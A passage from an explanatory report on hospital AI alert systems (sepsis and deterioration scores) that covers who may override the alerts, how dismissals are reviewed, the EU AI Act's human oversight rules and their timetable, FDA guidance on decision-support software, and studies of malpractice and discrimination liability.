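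A hospital can reduce the risk by randomly withholding alerts only for patients whose scores are just above the threshold. If the threshold is roughly right, this should do those patients little harm. The results would help the hospital set the threshold, but they wouldn't show whether staff are right to override alerts for patients with very high scores. Few ethics committees would let a hospital withhold those alerts, so reviewing the ones staff dismissed is a more realistic test.

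## Who may override: workflow, rules and liability

Sending dismissed alerts to a second reviewer changes who makes the final decision about them. Hospitals mostly determine who decides by how they route alerts, and most systems in use follow one of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who can override | What an override costs | Errors it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bedside clinician decides | The doctor or nurse caring for the patient | A click, or nothing | Hasty dismissals and unanswered alerts |
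| A remote reviewer filters alerts first | The reviewer, then the bedside doctor | The reviewer's time, and a telephone call if she passes the alert on | True alerts stopped by someone who can't see the patient |
| The software calls a response team | The team, after checking the record or the patient | The time of staff kept free for such calls | Needless visits, and ward staff who wait for the team |
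| An action goes ahead unless someone cancels it | The doctor | The effort of cancelling | Unwanted care, and silence mistaken for agreement |

The bedside clinician knows the patient best but often has the least time to think about the alert. The authority to override also depends on rank. A doctor can usually dismiss an alert on her own authority, but Beebe, the cancer nurse in California, said she needed a doctor's approval.

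A remote reviewer spares the ward many false alarms but adds a second person who can wrongly dismiss a true alert. Suppose that 17 of 100 alerts are true, and that the reviewer passes on 71 percent of the true ones and 25 percent of the false ones, the rates at which clinicians confirmed TREWS alerts. The bedside doctor then receives 33 alerts, 12 of them true. If she sorts these equally well, she acts on 9 true alerts and 5 false ones, so together they miss 8 of the 17 patients. Either one alone would have missed 5. The loss is smaller if both tend to miss the same patients. A remote reviewer therefore makes most sense on wards where staff have stopped reading alerts, because without one they would miss nearly all the true ones.

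If the software calls a response team, ward staff can't stop the visit, but the team can still decide that nothing needs doing. The mortality results from New Jersey and from Kaiser, which combines a remote reviewer with a response nurse, are encouraging, although both systems changed more than the routing of alerts. Ward nurses may begin to rely on the software to detect deterioration and do nothing for a patient whose score stays low. A hospital that adopts this arrangement has to make sure that nurses can still call the team without an alert.

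A default order goes ahead when the doctor is too busy to cancel it. That is tolerable for a palliative care consultation, which the patient can decline, but it would be dangerous for antibiotics, because most patients flagged for sepsis don't have it.

### Wide or narrow discretion

Wide discretion suits work where exceptions are hard to foresee. No protocol committee is likely to list every reason for withholding fluids, but Hart saw the dialysis catheter and immediately recognized it as one. The emergency doctors in the bleeding study also distinguished between patients who had the same score. A nurse who must ask permission before using such knowledge loses time and may not bother to ask. In fairness, a hospital that holds her responsible for the patient should also let her refuse a treatment she believes will harm him.

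The case for narrow discretion is that, if clinicians resemble the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied, a hospital that gives everyone the same freedom to override will get mostly bad overrides and a few very good ones. Strict rules can also protect junior staff. A new nurse who hesitates to wake a senior doctor at 3 a.m. can say that the protocol required the call.

Much of this disagreement goes away if the hospital has separate rules for checking patients and treating them. A bedside check does little harm, so requiring one after an alert prevents few overrides that would have helped patients. The clinician who does the check can still decide whether to give fluids or antibiotics. But mandatory checks require a reasonably accurate tool. With Duke's old alerts, nearly every check would have taken a nurse away from another patient for a false alarm.

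The people who write override rules need to know what work an alert interrupts. Goettl, the nursing leader whom Hagland interviewed, would include a nurse informaticist to explain how the alert moves through the record and a triage nurse to explain what happens when it arrives during an assessment.

### Reasons and second opinions

Hospitals often make clinicians give a reason before dismissing an alert, hoping that a moment's thought will prevent careless dismissals. But when most alerts are false, the extra work falls mainly on clinicians who are right to dismiss them. Accepting an alert takes no explanation, so the easiest way to save time is to accept it or click whichever reason comes first, as staff at the two Saudi hospitals seem to have done with drug alerts.

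A hospital can reduce this bias by asking for a reason only when the score is very high, where a dismissal is more likely to be a mistake, or by making it as much work to accept a score as to dismiss it. Clinicians' answers also depend on what they think the form is for. A doctor who expects a manager or lawyer to read her answer will choose a defensible reason over the true one.

Requiring a second clinician to review dismissals is more promising, because it adds a fresh judgment instead of paperwork. It also takes much more clinician time, since the reviewer has to look at every dismissed alert. Suppose a reviewer sorted the alerts dismissed in TREWS as accurately as the first clinicians sorted the original alerts. For every 1,000 dismissals, the reviewer would recover 89 of the 126 patients with sepsis and reopen 219 false alarms. Those figures are probably optimistic, because the first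 clinicians have already dealt with the easy cases.

Escalating only repeated dismissals reduces the workload, but repetition is a poor sign of danger. A patient whose readings are always abnormal may set off the same alert every few hours, and his nurse may be right to dismiss it every time. A better trigger is a score that has risen since the last dismissal, or a new abnormal result, because it gives the second clinician information the first didn't have. The hospital also has to specify who makes the final decision if the two disagree. A confident doctor may ignore a reviewer who can only advise, but letting the reviewer order treatment gives the final decision to someone who may never have seen the patient.

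### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal right to override. Its human oversight rule, in the amended text given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies that supply "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output in any particular situation, and to stop the system safely.

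The article protects the powers of whoever is assigned oversight, but it doesn't require that person to be at the bedside. It therefore doesn't give every nurse a right to override. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the law, Article 26(2) makes the deployer, such as a hospital, responsible for ensuring that overseers have competence, training, authority and support. A hospital could perhaps comply by giving that authority to a remote reviewer while still requiring its ward nurses to follow the protocol.

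Article 14 also doesn't require anyone to count or review overrides. The Act's article on record-keeping requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, which could capture overrides, but it doesn't mention them by name. Article 14 does require second opinions in one setting outside medicine. When software identifies a person remotely from a face or other bodily feature, two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Hospitals that escalate dismissals instead add a check when someone rejects the software's output.

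None of this binds hospitals yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed the high-risk rules to August 2, 2028, for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices. The rules take effect on December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency patient triage. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design stays the same, and this may apply to some public hospitals. A private hospital that installs a sepsis tool in 2027 and does not significantly change its design might therefore never have to meet Article 14.

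Suppliers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, a weaker duty than the original requirement to ensure it.

The rules for medical devices could still change before 2028. In December 2025 the Commission proposed that the Act no longer apply directly to most AI-enabled devices. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that Parliament and the Council rejected this in May 2026, when they agreed on the new timetable. But the Commission had also included the idea in its revision of the device laws, and Taylor Wessing expects the question to be settled mainly there (*Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, 2026). The Parliament's health committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación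 de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported on November 25 that the full Parliament would vote in December. If the change is adopted, the Commission would have to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed device rules. The right to override might then reach hospitals through those rules, or in a weaker form.

### The United States

American rules mostly govern the software and leave the hospital to decide who may override it. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which tools the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates as medical devices. The FDA published this guidance on January 6 and reissued it with a small correction on January 29. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four criteria. Two of these are that the software supports a clinician's decision without directing it, and that the clinician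 can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so doesn't rely mainly on the software.

According to the guidance text in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the FDA treats software as a device if it detects sepsis from a patient's record and alerts a clinician, or if it looks for deterioration in hourly pulse and oxygen readings. The agency reasons that a clinician with an urgent decision to make is unlikely to have time to check the basis for an alert. Urgency also worsens automation bias, in which clinicians follow bad advice or fail to act because no alert appeared.

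*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation for the FDA, explains that the agency no longer considers urgency when judging whether software merely supports a decision, but still does when judging whether the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The revision doesn't change the result for a sepsis alert. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) likewise concludes that the revision doesn't fundamentally deregulate the software, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to cut unnecessary rules.

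Mortality predictions are harder to classify. The FDA regards a tool as a device if it predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements and is meant to guide immediate escalation. It doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a tool that estimates mortality 90 days and one year after a lung transplant to help doctors and patients plan. A 30-day prediction that prompts a goals-of-care discussion, like the one at BJC HealthCare, resembles the transplant tool in purpose, but its time horizon falls between the two. The guidance sets no general cut-off in hours or days. It classes a forecast of a cardiovascular event within 24 hours as time-critical, but it does the same for a forecast of hospitalization for heart failure, for which it gives no time limit.

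The FDA's approach assumes that a clinician with time and a good explanation can judge a recommendation independently. The JAMA trial casts some doubt on this, since explanations did little to help clinicians notice biased predictions. The guidance is not binding, gives clinicians no right to override, and doesn't recommend that hospitals count overrides.

Federal rules for health-record software come closer to requiring a count of overrides, but only for decision support based on fixed clinical rules. Under a rule that the federal health IT office finalized in December 2023, certified record systems must let users give feedback on that kind of support and must be able to export the feedback with the action taken, the user, the date and the place. For predictive tools, the rule did not require feedback, but it made vendors tell users how developers built and tested the tools the vendors supply.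 In December 2025 the office proposed dropping this disclosure requirement as part of a wider deregulation.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It recommends that hospitals set up formal governance of AI, monitor their tools after installation, train staff and report safety incidents confidentially. A hospital would struggle to monitor a sepsis alert well without looking at how staff respond to it. But the guidance is voluntary, so a hospital that never reviews overrides does not break any accreditation standard by ignoring the guidance.

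State lawmakers have mostly dealt with other uses of medical AI. A California law in force since 2025 stops health insurers from letting software alone deny care as medically unnecessary, and a 2025 Oregon law bars AI systems from using the title of nurse. Neither law protects a nurse who overrides an alert. Georgia's HB 887, a 2024 bill that did not pass, would have required someone with the power to override AI to review health care decisions based on it. California also forbids hospitals to retaliate against staff who report unsafe care. That could help a nurse who complains about a protocol, but it is less clear whether the protection covers a nurse who simply declines to follow one.

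### Liability for following and for rejecting

In an American malpractice case, the central question is usually whether the doctor acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have. Following a tool's advice is therefore fairly safe for the doctor when the advice is to give standard treatment, but risky when it departs from that treatment. Rejecting advice carries a different risk because it leaves a record. If a patient dies of sepsis, the family's lawyer can show the jury that the doctor dismissed an alert.

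Experiments with mock jurors suggest that such a record matters. In a 2021 study, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had about 2,000 American adults judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly improve their judgement of the doctor.

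Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested a case closer to a missed alert, in which a radiologist overlooked a brain haemorrhage. About 73 percent of mock jurors sided with the patient if an AI had detected the bleeding, compared with 50 percent if the AI had missed it too. Jurors were more lenient when they learned how often the AI raised false alarms. A jury sees the one true alert a doctor dismissed, but not the many false ones the same doctor rightly dismissed. A hospital that knows its alerts' predictive value can supply that context. Both experiments used short written cases, without the expert witnesses or deliberation of a real trial, and neither involved a forecast.

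Discrimination law can push doctors the other way. A 2024 federal rule, § 92.210, prohibits health care providers that receive federal money from discriminating through decision-support tools on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Providers must also make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use these traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule was still in force in October 2026, although a 2025 executive order directs agencies to give low priority to cases based only on unequal effects. The rule does not require providers to count overrides, though breaking them down by patient group would be one sensible way to look for problems.

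Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, built an economic model of how this liability might change doctors' behaviour. A doctor chooses between two treatments, one of which is right and brings the patient a benefit *b*. On her own, she picks the right one with probability *q*. A tool picks it with probability *a*, and consulting the tool has a net cost *k*. If the tool is less accurate for a disadvantaged group, and she follows a wrong recommendation for a patient in that group, she also expects a liability cost *L*. She consults the tool when

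*a* × *b* − (1 − *a*) × *L* − *k* > *q* × *b*

Suppose the benefit is 100, the net cost is 5, and the tool is right for 90 percent of advantaged patients and 80 percent of disadvantaged ones. Without liability, the doctor consults it when her own chance of being right is below 85 percent for an advantaged patient or below 75 percent for a disadvantaged one. If her confidence is spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent, she consults it for 70 percent of advantaged patients and 50 percent of disadvantaged ones. A liability cost of 50 lowers the cut-off for disadvantaged patients to 65 percent, so she consults the tool for only 30 percent of them. The liability rule is meant to protect these patients, but it reduces their access to a tool that is less accurate for them but still useful.

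In the model, the doctor never overrides advice she has asked for, because she would not bother to ask for advice she was going to ignore. That result doesn't apply to hospital alerts, which arrive whether or not anyone asks. With the same numbers, a doctor without liability would reject an unrequested recommendation only if she had given that treatment less than a 20 percent chance of being right. With liability, she would reject it below 27 percent. This kind of liability would therefore probably lead doctors to override prognostic alerts more often for disadvantaged patients.

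Luan and colleagues leave malpractice out of their model, so a doctor who rejects correct advice faces no consequence beyond the harm to the patient. The jurors' reactions suggest that she would face others in practice, and nobody has measured which pressure is stronger. Luan and colleagues also place the liability on the individual doctor because they assume that hospitals pass it down to their staff through employment terms and policies.

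In the model, greater liability can eventually help disadvantaged patients because the company that makes the tool earns a fee each time a doctor uses it. As doctors consult the tool less for these patients, the company has more reason to improve its accuracy for them, and at high enough liability the company makes it equally accurate for everyone. Use for disadvantaged patients therefore falls at first and then recovers as liability rises. A company that charges hospitals a flat fee would have less reason to make these improvements, at least until the contract came up for renewal.

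Luan and colleagues find that legally requiring equal accuracy can leave both groups worse off. Because improving the tool for the disadvantaged group costs more, the company may meet the requirement mainly by letting accuracy fall for everyone else. Payment for each use can then lead doctors to consult the tool even when it doesn't help the patient.
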